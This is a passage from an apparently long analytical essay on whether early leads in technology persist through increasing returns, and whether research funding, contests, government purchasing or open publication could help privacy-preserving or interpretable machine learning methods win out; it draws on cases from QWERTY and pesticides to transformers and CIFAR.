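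Insecticides gained their early lead on merit. They performed very well at first, but their relative value fell as insects evolved resistance and spraying killed the predators that had kept other pests in check. Cotton growers in Texas, for example, moved toward integrated pest management after the tobacco budworm, a caterpillar that attacks cotton, became resistant to the available insecticides in the late 1960s. The crisis reduced the value of the old method for all of them at about the same time, so nobody had to switch first. The increasing returns are also local, so an organisation that wants to change the method can persuade one district at a time, which is far easier than changing a keyboard layout that typists everywhere share.

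Infrastructure influenced whether early American manufacturers made electric or petrol cars. In 1900 they made more electric cars, but petrol cars dominated by the 1920s. The usual explanation is that batteries were heavy and gave too little range. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars*, examined data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942 and found that access to electricity strongly influenced which type manufacturers chose. Their statistical model implies that most producers would probably have chosen electric cars if the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier.

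That is a large conclusion to draw from a counterfactual model. It also concerns which cars producers offered, not how many they sold, so a car that sold ten units counts the same as the Ford Model T. The direction of the finding is still believable, because an electric car is of little use if its owner can't charge it at home or on the road. The slow spread of the grid was hardly a small accident of the kind in Arthur's model. The lesson is more about timing, since a technique can lose because something it depends on arrives too late. By the time the grid had spread, gasoline cars already had filling stations, mechanics and cheap mass production.

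Electric cars came back about a century later. Lithium-ion batteries, first developed for portable electronics, removed much of their old disadvantage, and governments added subsidies and emission rules. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025* reports more than 17 million electric car sales in 2024, including plug-in hybrids, or over a fifth of all new cars sold. Petrol's enormous lead did not protect it once a rival began to improve quickly with technology from another industry. Still, that lead lasted about a hundred years, which is longer than most funders plan for.

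### Experiments that rerun history

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying life's tape" to ask whether evolution would take the same course again. Clancy applies the question to technology and judges that small-scale versions of the experiment show at least noticeable path dependence. Unlike historians, experimenters can start the same contest several times and count how often each competitor wins.

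Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, did this with music. They invited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group could not see what others had chosen, and the researchers used its downloads as a measure of each song's quality. They divided the remaining visitors among eight separate "worlds", which all started with no downloads. These visitors saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

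The results differed considerably across the eight worlds, so quality alone did not decide success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th in the independent group came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, instead of scattering them over the page, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

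A follow-up experiment is closer to what a funder would do, because it gave some songs an artificial lead. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let a market run for a while, then secretly inverted the download counts shown to some of the later visitors, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Most songs given a false lead did better than they otherwise would have. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and the inversion led people to download less music overall.

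These experiments are strong evidence that the order of early choices can matter, because they used random assignment and real replications. They are less informative about technology. A song doesn't improve when more people download it, so an early lead could only influence which songs people tried and what they thought of them. Software that gains documentation and bug fixes from its users has an additional source of increasing returns. But a company can test software much more carefully than a teenager tests a free song.

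Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, found the opposite in the platform experiment described earlier. Each participant's earnings depended on who else joined the same platform, and players never got stuck on the inferior option. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that lock-in to a worse product is mainly a theorist's worry and seldom a problem in real markets.

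The experiment doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. The participants knew how much they could earn on each platform and could switch in the next round without retraining, so a few people could try the better platform at little risk, and the others had a clear reason to follow. The typists of the 1890s could not compare layouts so easily, and learning a second one took weeks. Hossain and Morgan do show that increasing returns alone needn't produce a bad outcome, even when the inferior option starts first. Together with the music experiments, their result suggests that luck matters most when the options are close in quality or people can't easily tell which is better.

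### How far the first premise holds

The weaker version of premise 1 holds, since an early lead can persist against rivals that are about as good. QWERTY is a plausible example, and the music experiments show a related effect under controlled conditions. There is less evidence that a lead can persist against a clearly better rival. Chemical pest control is the most convincing case, because we can identify why a farmer can't profit from switching alone. Light water is a possible case. Economists chose most of these cases because they looked like lock-in, so they can't show how often early leads last.

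David objects to putting the whole burden of proof on people who suspect lock-in, and asks why sceptics shouldn't have to show that the losses are small. His objection is fair in economics, where neither side can observe the best possible history. But people who ask a funder for early investment are relying on a prediction, and they should have evidence for it.

The early leads that lasted were those where people had built skills or equipment around one technique that were worth less with any other. QWERTY had trained typists, light water had operating reactors, and petrol cars had filling stations. Switching was hardest where one user couldn't do it alone, as with a farmer whose neighbours spray pesticide. The leads gave way when circumstances changed for many users at once, as when insects became resistant or batteries became much better. The number of published papers is therefore a poor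 measure of a machine learning method's early lead. Tools, trained engineers and working systems that depend on the method would be better measures.

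## Whether machine learning techniques gain from being adopted first

In machine learning, the counterparts of trained typists and working reactors are chips, software libraries, people who know a method, tuned training recipes, and benchmarks. Premise 2 requires some of these to improve as more people use a technique. The improvement must also help that technique more than its rivals, because a better chip that helps them all equally gives none of them a lead.

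### Chips and the hardware lottery

A research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Her main example is neural networks, in which each layer multiplies a grid of input numbers by a grid of weights, an operation called matrix multiplication. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 takes a billion multiplications, but no entry in the result depends on any other, so a chip can compute many entries at once. Each input number is also used in 1,000 of the multiplications, so the chip can reuse it after fetching it from memory.

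An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles long sequences of varied instructions well, but it works through them largely one after another and loses time moving numbers to and from memory. A graphics processor, or GPU, performs the same simple operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it for video games and animation, and researchers began using it for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker illustrates the difference with two projects that trained a network to recognise cats. Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012, and a year later another team used two CPU cores and four GPUs.

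GPUs work best when the grids are dense, meaning that nearly every entry matters, and they handle irregular arithmetic poorly. Unstructured pruning, for example, shrinks a trained network by deleting the individual weights that matter least, wherever they are. The remaining weights are scattered across the grid, so a chip that processes whole blocks saves little time from the deletions. Capsule networks, which were designed to help image-recognition models track how the parts of an object fit together, had a similar problem because they added steps that are not plain matrix multiplications. Hooker reports that these steps run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

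Specialised chips then make it harder to switch away from neural networks. At the time of Hooker's essay, a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so it made commercial sense only if customers would need it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for operations they expect to last, and matrix multiplication is the safest choice. Each generation makes neural networks cheaper to run, which attracts more users and helps pay for the next generation. Someone with a different idea must prove its value on chips that do not suit it or find a backer for new ones.

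This is a convincing account of increasing returns but weaker evidence that a better method lost, because nobody knows how capsule networks would have performed on chips designed for them. Manufacturers can also adapt, as they did for pruning. By 2020 they had begun to sell chips that supported some networks with missing weights, because many customers wanted smaller models.

Two Google DeepMind engineers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, give both sides of the argument on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. They describe researchers rewriting many kinds of problems as chains of matrix multiplications, because any problem in that form benefits at once from decades of work on chips and compilers. They also present the view that deep learning won fairly, by improving most when given more computing power, and that a standard chip lets ideas compete on equal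 terms. However, the terms are equal only among ideas that people can express as matrix multiplication.

A good enough algorithm can also overcome a hardware disadvantage. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg cite k-d trees, which organise data so that a program can find similar items without checking every one. The speedup was comparable to the 30,000-fold gain from chip progress between the 1980s and 2020. Few algorithms improve that much, so researchers can't plan on a gain of that size.

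### Software, skills, recipes and benchmarks

*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of "unification" in machine learning. Around 2015, deep learning largely displaced other general methods, at least in work on images and language. Transformers then began to replace the separate designs that researchers had used for each: convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time.

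Unification now lets a researcher who works on images borrow techniques from a paper about language, which is an increasing return to adoption. Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that it also makes switching extremely hard. Someone who tries a different approach has less software to build on, fewer published findings and weaker intuitions about what will work, and can expect less interest in the results.

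The transformer shares much of this advantage with other models. Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are mainly tools for computing gradients, which show how to adjust each weight to reduce a model's errors. They help with any model trained by gradient descent, which repeats such adjustments many times, so recurrent networks benefit too. Methods that learn in some other way benefit much less.

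Skills are more specific to particular topics. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, and treated two topics as close if the same authors tended to write about both. Countries were more likely to start specialising in a topic if they already specialised in topics close to it. This may be because expertise carries over more easily to neighbouring topics than to distant ones, though a country's industries or funding priorities could also explain it. If expertise is the reason, engineers will adopt a privacy method sooner when it builds on training methods they already know.

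A technique's score depends partly on how much effort people have put into it, including into its recipe, the settings and small design choices that make a model train well. In metric learning, where a model learns to judge how similar two items are, Fishman and Hancox-Li report that a decade of apparent progress largely disappeared once researchers allowed for the extra computing power behind the newer methods. In image recognition, researchers gave an older convolutional design some of the improvements introduced with transformers, and it became competitive with transformers on large datasets.

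In both cases, however, the newer technique had received the extra effort. New methods are easier to publish than better-tuned old ones, so this source of returns often disadvantages the technique that came first. The convolutional example also shows that rivals can copy a recipe, which makes it a weak basis for a lasting lead.

Benchmarks can strengthen an existing lead. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) describe a loop in which researchers invest in models that score well on popular tests, other models improve more slowly because they get less work, and their low scores discourage people from working on them. Developers also learn from the errors of earlier models on the same test, which helps most when the new model resembles the old ones. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how strong the loop is. Its example is Bayesian models, which represent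 uncertainty as probabilities. According to the paper, nobody knows whether they could match neural networks with equal resources.

### Has AI research narrowed?

If these returns are strong, research should concentrate on fewer subjects over time. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, first posted in 2020. They downloaded 1.84 million articles from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, and picked out those about AI by subject category and vocabulary. An algorithm then grouped words that tended to occur in the same abstracts into 750 topics. The researchers dropped 193 as too generic or too hard to interpret.

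They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is high when papers are spread evenly across topics. Weitzman's measure adds up how different the topics are and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao-Stirling measure combines the two ideas by multiplying each pair of topics' shares of the papers by the distance between them, then adding up the results. If two topics at a distance of 1 each have half the papers, they contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, but they contribute only 0.09 if one has 90 percent of the papers and the other has 10 percent.

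Diversity, as measured by balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. By Weitzman's measure, it mostly levelled off earlier. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other samples and another topic model, they generally found the same plateau and sometimes a decline. The field had stopped broadening, but the evidence that it had narrowed is weaker. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, the OECD essay on the study, describes the decline more firmly than these results justify. It is more careful in interpreting concentration, and acknowledges that researchers may simply be avoiding unproductive lines of research.

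Companies covered a narrower range of research topics than universities and other institutions. Klinger and colleagues drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on topics such as advertising, recommendation systems and GPU performance, while universities worked more on medical uses, law and ethics.

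A comparison of 188 individual organisations is less conclusive. After adjusting for the number of papers each published, the researchers estimated lower diversity for companies in 15 of 18 versions of the calculation, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance in 13 of the 18. Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the least diverse institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft, so funding more university research would not guarantee more diversity.

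All of this describes the field before ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues, whose data end in 2021, found that papers became more evenly spread across topics until about 2012, roughly five years before the plateau in the arXiv data, and less evenly spread afterwards. One possible reason for the gap is that Zhou and colleagues used journals and conferences, while whole research communities were still starting to post on arXiv in the 2010s. More recently, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the topics of computer science papers were becoming more alike as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI, while topic diversity in physics and mathematics hardly changed.

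The topics researchers focus on can change very quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their extracted keywords, which was under 4 percent of the 2022 total. In 2025 there were 3,720, or about 19 percent. At the main conference on language research, the number of papers on neural machine translation peaked in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

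Such a surge is consistent with increasing returns, because researchers follow one another, but it also shows that an established topic can be displaced within three years. A concentrated field does not necessarily neglect privacy. In the data of Klinger and colleagues, the share of topics linked to security and cryptography, including differential privacy, grew from the mid-2010s, while deep learning was becoming dominant.

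### Leaving one architecture for another

The strongest evidence against lock-in is how quickly researchers replaced the designs that came before the transformer. Convolutional networks had dominated image recognition since about 2012, and recurrent networks were standard for translation, when Google researchers introduced the transformer for translation in 2017. By 2022, transformers held the top five places on the largest image-classification benchmark and first place for speech recognition and most language tasks, according to Fishman and Hancox-Li. Transformers displaced the older designs in about five years, even though those designs had software, experienced engineers and years of tuning behind them. In image recognition, transformers may have been only about as good as the convolutional networks they replaced.

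Transformers replaced recurrent networks quickly partly because they made better use of existing chips. A recurrent network has to process the tenth word of a sentence before the eleventh, which leaves much of a GPU idle during training. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, and it could run on the same chips and use the same libraries. In Arthur's model, a lead protects a technique only through benefits of adoption that its rivals lack, and transformers had most of those benefits from the start.

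The transformer is now the established design, and its difficulty with long texts provides another test. In standard attention, a model compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear-attention and state-space layers carry forward a fixed-size summary, so their work only doubles. In 2025, several companies released models that mix these layers with standard attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear use linear attention in three of every four layers, and IBM's hybrid Granite 4.0 models have nine state-space layers for each attention layer. These companies could change part of a model while keeping their chips and much of their software, which made the move far less risky than a complete switch.

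MiniMax, a Chinese company, combined mostly linear attention with some full attention in a model released in January 2025, then returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers explained that the mixed design had been weaker at complex reasoning and that the software for linear attention was less mature. The weaker reasoning is a flaw in the design itself, while the immature software is the kind of disadvantage that comes from having fewer users. It is unclear from MiniMax's decision how much each problem mattered. Several leading companies also publish too little about their designs for outsiders to check how much they use alternatives to full attention.

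Diffusion language models also depart from standard practice. Most language models write one word or word fragment at a time, from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a text full of gaps or noise and fills in many positions over several passes. LLaDA, which researchers in China released in 2025, has 8 billion parameters, and its developers reported results comparable to those of a similar-sized Llama 3 model from Meta. LLaDA is itself a transformer, and the training of another diffusion model, Dream 7B, started from the weights of an ordinary language model. Developers can therefore abandon left-to-right writing while keeping the transformer, and can sometimes reuse the training of an existing model. This shows that the change is technically feasible, but not whether many users want it.

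### What a new method has to fit

All these alternatives belong to the same family of large networks trained by gradient descent on parallel chips. Researchers can change architecture fairly easily because they can keep using the same chips, libraries and basic skills. Leaving the family would mean giving up most of these at once. Increasing returns are therefore much stronger for the family than for any one architecture, and they are probably still growing, since companies keep spending more on chips that suit the family.

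That makes lock-in to the family possible, but it doesn't establish it. Nobody has shown that a rival could do as well on language or images with equal investment. Google designs its own chips and wrote TensorFlow, so it depends less than most companies on what others have built. It still chose the same family, which suggests that merit is a large part of the explanation. This evidence is imperfect, because Google hires from the same pool of researchers as everyone else, and they read the same papers.

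The prospects of a privacy or interpretability method depend mainly on how much of the existing hardware and software it can use. Federated learning can train ordinary networks with ordinary libraries, although it needs extra software to coordinate the devices. Training with differential privacy also runs on GPUs, but standard libraries are not perfectly suited to it. They save time by combining many people's data in one calculation, while the usual method limits each person's influence separately. Better software can reduce the resulting slowdown without a new chip.

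Homomorphic encryption is poorly suited to AI chips because it relies on exact arithmetic with very large whole numbers, while the chips are fastest with short, approximate ones. Programmers can run it on GPUs, but a large speedup may require special chips, and manufacturers will hesitate to develop those before there are customers. Research grants that fund only better algorithms would not solve that problem.

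Mechanistic interpretability benefits from the transformer's dominance because a tool built for one transformer may work on the next with small changes. But Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that a model may use a separate mechanism for each task rather than a few general ones, in which case an explanation of how it translates text may reveal little about how it does arithmetic. A short rule list runs on any computer, but it gains almost nothing from the money that others spend on GPUs, so competing neural networks keep getting cheaper while its cost stays the same.

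A method that fits existing hardware and software is easier to adopt but also easier to abandon. A company that trains with differential privacy on ordinary GPUs can switch the protection off and keep its chips, its libraries and most of its code. These are nearly as useful for ordinary training, so they give the company little reason to stay with the private version. Special chips for homomorphic encryption would be much harder to introduce, but a company that had bought them would have a reason to keep using them. For methods that run on standard equipment, an early lead would have to come from things that help only the private or interpretable version, such as engineers who know how to tune it and systems that depend on it.

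## Whether research funding decides which technique wins

Premise 3 holds only if funding can help a technique beat its rivals. Most careful studies of research funding measure how much scientists produce or which topics they study, and very few follow rival techniques until one wins. Still, these studies and the history of AI give some idea of what a funder can achieve.

### What it costs to change what scientists study

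The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues targeted calls that set aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. He measured how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier publications, then looked at who applied. Scientists who apply for a distant topic accept a difficult change of direction for a chance at the money, so the pattern of applications shows roughly how much money it takes to prompt that change.

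In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a summary for general readers, Myers wrote that a scientist would have to expect to receive about $4 million to change their research by 30 percent. The funding calls he studied offered about $2 million to $3 million each, and no common NIH grant pays as much as $4 million. Applicants also cared much more about the topic than about the budget. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to a call affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

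Myers estimated the grants' effects by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so a grant of this size changed scientists' direction only temporarily. Targeted grants may still be good value, because more productive scientists tended to pursue them, which Myers thinks may more than offset the extra cost.

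Winning the money seems to have made even less difference in Sweden. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, studied targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved toward the topic of a call more than similar scientists who didn't apply, but winning and losing applicants moved at about the same rate. Perhaps writing a proposal gave the losing applicants a plan that they then carried out with other money, or perhaps people applied because they were already moving that way. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which. If the calls did change people's plans, announcing a topic may matter more than funding work on it.

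Machine learning researchers can probably change topic more easily than biomedical scientists, who may have to rebuild a laboratory. Thousands of them took up language models within three years without any funder having to pay each one $4 million. But the same flexibility makes it easy for researchers to leave privacy work after moving into it.

Targeted funding may also reduce the impact of research when it draws scientists away from the areas they know, according to *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026). The paper cites the conclusion that funders do best by supporting people already in the field, but a small field has few such people. Paying for doctoral students may be a better option, since they have no established topic to give up.

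### What public money adds to private invention

It is hard to show that public research leads to private invention, because funders tend to support areas that already look promising, where companies might have invented just as much without the grants. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using an NIH funding rule. Each institute funds applications in order of their scores until its money runs out, so the last application to receive a grant is hardly better than the first to miss one.

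Suppose a research area has ten NIH grant applications close to the funding cutoff. About five would usually be funded, but seven may be funded by chance. The two extra grants are a windfall that has little to do with how promising the area is. Azoulay and colleagues compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls and traced the funded research through scientific papers to the patents that cited them. They also counted related private patents that cited no NIH work, in case public projects were displacing private ones. An additional $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants.

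This is strong evidence that public funding increases private invention, at least in medicine. It is weaker evidence that a funder can choose what gets invented, since half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. A similar spillover in machine learning could work against a privacy funder. For example, research on faster training under differential privacy might produce a technique that speeds up ordinary training just as much. Private training would then improve without getting any closer to overtaking ordinary training.

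The clearest lasting effect comes from a much larger programme. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development made one of the largest public investments in applied research in the country's history. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on all the inventions it funded and found that the contracts helped create local technology clusters, where high-tech employment and new businesses also grew. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute them largely to the benefits that inventors and firms get from being near others in the same field, which is a form of increasing returns.

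So public investment can have effects that last for decades after it ends. But the study explains where invention took place, not why one design beat another. The government also kept spending heavily on military technology during the Cold War, so public support for the regions did not end in 1945. And a wartime programme with nearly unlimited political support is a poor guide to what a grant scheme for privacy research can do.

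### How neural networks lost their support

Neural networks lost their research funding but later won anyway. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and switched on its output if the total exceeded a threshold. Its rival was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. By the end of the 1960s most researchers had given up on neural networks, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do.

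One limitation of the perceptron is that no choice of weights can turn its output on when exactly one of two inputs is on and keep it off otherwise. Suppose the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*. The output must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be below zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is also greater than *t*, so the output wrongly switches on when both inputs are on.

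An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, because it can detect when both inputs are on and keep the output off. Researchers knew this by 1961, but they lacked a reliable rule for training the weights of the units in the middle.

For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of those involved. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford repeatedly failed to train networks with several layers and around 1965 turned to adaptive antennas, for which its learning rule worked very well. Charles Rosen's group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute had the same trouble with training. Its funding ran out in 1966, and it moved to symbolic AI, hired one of Minsky's former students and built a mobile robot with money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Both groups had left the field before *Perceptrons*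 appeared, although many of the book's arguments were already circulating.

Rosenblatt carried on with less and less money. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. A colleague of Rosenblatt's at Cornell remembered him having hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a 1969 law tied military research to military needs. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the larger figure includes his other projects, such as experiments on memory in rats. He never got the money for the large machine he wanted. Denicoff doubted that it would have made much difference, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt earlier, thought it would have been pointless with the electronics of the time, though both men had reason to defend their agency's decisions.

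In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran gives more weight to power than to technical failure. He argues that people came to believe neural networks had been refuted because symbolic AI had become established, with its own system for allocating resources. He is right that there was no refutation. Minsky and Papert wrote proofs about networks with one trainable layer, but offered only an "intuitive judgment" that more layers would not help. ARPA's support also gave the main symbolic AI centres much better access to computers. But Widrow and Rosen both told Olazaran that they had got stuck on the training problem, and neither blamed the funding agencies alone. Both sides also received public money. According to Communications of the ACM, the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky's early work too.

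More money might have kept people working on the training problem. The solution was backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Paul Werbos had worked out the essentials in a thesis by 1974, but the method became widely known only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986. A larger community would probably have noticed Werbos's work sooner. Even so, the computers of the 1970s could have trained only tiny networks, so the loss of funding may have delayed neural networks by a decade without affecting how useful they eventually became.

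The history of AI gives less reason to think that funders can pick a lasting winner. Symbolic AI had ARPA's money, the best computers, its own programming language and a generation of trained researchers. It led for decades but still lost most of the field once neural networks could do things it could not.

### A small programme and a large return

In 2004, when few researchers took neural networks seriously, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a small programme on neural computation led by Hinton. It helped people already working on neural networks, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, meet and collaborate. In *Deep Learning*, a 2015 review in Nature, the three men credited this group with reviving interest in deep networks around 2006. They were describing their own programme, but other accounts of the period largely agree.

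The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a convolutional network trained on more than a million labelled pictures. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The design dated from the 1980s, and GPUs had made it practical to train at that size. All the layers were trained together, whereas the group's best-known early idea was to train a network one layer at a time before adjusting the whole.

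CIFAR's main contribution was therefore to keep a small community together until enough data and fast enough chips were available. A Swiss laboratory outside the group was winning smaller image-recognition contests with GPU-trained networks by 2011, so neural networks would probably have returned without CIFAR, perhaps a few years later. The programme also supported a method that was about to become much more accurate than its rivals, so nobody needed persuading to adopt it after 2012. A privacy funder may not have that advantage.

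### How contests chose a winner without naming one

A funder can also influence a field by deciding how to measure success. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson trace the dominance of deep learning to a change in American funding in the late 1980s. Until then, agencies had mostly let AI researchers explore and judge one another's work. The agencies cut funding when the results disappointed them. The US government then reorganised parts of the field around benchmark contests, beginning with tasks such as speech recognition that had military and commercial uses.

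In a contest of this kind, every team receives the same training examples, and the organisers score each system on examples they have withheld. An official can then compare a system built on linguistic theory with one built on statistics without understanding either. Newcomers can enter without accepting any particular theory, and a team that improves the score by two points has a clear result to publish. Because only the score counts, the contest favours whichever approach turns more data and computing power into higher accuracy, and deep learning eventually did that better than any other approach.

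On this account, the agencies did a great deal to prepare the way for deep learning but never chose it. Koch and Peterson support the argument with interviews and computational analysis of research papers, but they can't observe what would have happened without the contests. The timing is also a difficulty, because other statistical methods won most of the contests for about the first twenty years. The contests may have ensured that some method requiring large amounts of data would win, while better chips and larger datasets determined which one and when.

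The mechanism is useful to a funder because it can redirect many scientists at once. An agency could run a contest in which every entry must satisfy a fixed privacy limit and the most accurate one wins. Ordinary models would be ineligible, and even a small gain in accuracy under the limit would be publishable. That would direct effort toward private methods for as long as researchers cared about the contest. Companies could still ignore it and use the ordinary leaderboard. DARPA later chose to fund interpretability research directly, through its explainable AI programme.

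### The state as a customer

Governments also buy technology, and Chinese police forces have bought a lot of face recognition. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied the companies that supplied it. A police contract could give a company access to huge amounts of surveillance video for training its software. Some forces had many more cameras than others, so some contracts came with much more data. The economists compared how much new software the companies produced before and after contracts with more data and contracts with less.

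Companies with data-rich contracts later developed substantially more commercial software than those with data-poor ones. Because all of these companies had a police contract, revenue and prestige are unlikely to explain the whole difference. More likely, companies could reuse the data, or the algorithms they had trained on them, in products for private customers. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same economists and Andrew Kao found that local unrest led authorities to buy more face recognition, and that the companies they hired then innovated more for both government and commercial buyers. Unrest is useful for studying the effect of government demand because it creates that demand for reasons largely unrelated to how good a company's software already is.

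These studies are good evidence that a state can steer private AI development toward a use it wants, but they do not show that China changed the underlying technique. Face recognition companies worldwide were using deep learning, and the Chinese police bought the application without favoring one kind of network over a competitive rival.

A government that wanted privacy-preserving methods could copy part of this arrangement. Public agencies hold health and tax records that companies would like to learn from. If an agency allowed access only through privacy-preserving methods, companies would have to build the tools and train the staff, and could then use both elsewhere. This would be closer to the Navy's role in light-water reactors than a research grant is, because it would create working systems. It may be harder to arrange, since the video was valuable to Chinese companies because they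 could use it freely.

### Can public money still matter?

This may be out of date if companies now spend so much that public funders have little influence. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that companies built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Non-military US agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion. The industry figure covers more than one country and far more than research, but no reasonable correction would close the gap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from about 60 percent a year earlier.

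A funder can't outbid the companies building large models, but it may not need to, because the return on a small sum depends on how many others are working on the same problem. CIFAR's funding of neural network research mattered in 2004 because hardly anyone else was paying for it. Universities also remain the leading source of the most highly cited AI papers, and graduates who learn a privacy method on a public grant may take it into a company. The argument for small grants applies only to neglected problems, however, and companies were already putting some money into both privacy and interpretability by 2020. Public money probably adds most where companies have little to gain, such as in tools that let outsiders check a system its owner would prefer to keep closed.

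The size of industry also makes it harder for a funded technique to win. A company that trains the largest models can test a public laboratory's method at a scale no university can afford, and return to its usual method if the new one performs worse. Its choice then influences everyone who builds on its models and tools.

### Speed, direction and the final winner

The strongest evidence is for funding's effect on how fast a technique develops. Azoulay and colleagues show that public grants lead to additional private inventions. The loss of support probably slowed neural networks in the 1970s, and CIFAR probably hastened their return. All of these effects can occur without increasing returns.

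Funders can also change the direction of research, though ordinary grants are a weak way to do it. The effect that Myers measured faded within five years. Contests and government contracts look more powerful because they change what a whole field or industry is rewarded for, so each researcher or company has its own reason to change direction.

There is little evidence that research grants alone can decide which of two techniques wins. The nearest example is the light-water reactor, but the US Navy bought reactors as well as research. Funding might still decide a close contest, which would be hard to detect afterwards because the winner would look like the better technique. But premise 3 requires a lead in adoption. The funder in Arthur's model paid directly for adoptions, whereas most grants pay for papers, which add to a technique's lead only if people use what they describe.

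## Whether open publication decides which technique wins

Premise 3 also relies on openness. Publishing methods, code and data generally speeds up research, but it less obviously favours one technique over another, because researchers working on rival techniques can often use the same material.

### What each kind of openness saves the next user

An open paper saves its readers the work of discovering the method themselves, and sometimes the price of a journal. That price matters little to most scientists. When the NIH began to require free access to the papers it funds, other researchers seem to have cited those papers only slightly more, probably because most could already read them. Machine learning researchers post most of their papers online for free, so openness rarely gives one method an advantage over another.

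Open code saves users from writing and debugging the method again. This is especially useful for differential privacy, where a small programming error can break the mathematical guarantee without showing in the results. Open data save users from collecting and labelling examples. Open weights save them from training a model and let them run, alter and examine an existing one on their own computers.

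A developer can release a model's weights and still withhold a lot about it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) separates open weights from open source, which requires the freedom to study how a system works and inspect its components. It warns of "open-washing", in which a developer calls a model open for the reputational or legal benefit without releasing enough to justify the name. According to *Instella* (2025), which presents a small language model released with its data recipes and training code, most open-weight models come without their training data, training pipeline or settings. Outsiders can't reproduce such a model, and they have trouble checking whether its training data included the test questions.

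### Mice, cell cultures and satellite images

The best evidence on openness comes from biology and earth science, where access to some research materials changed suddenly.

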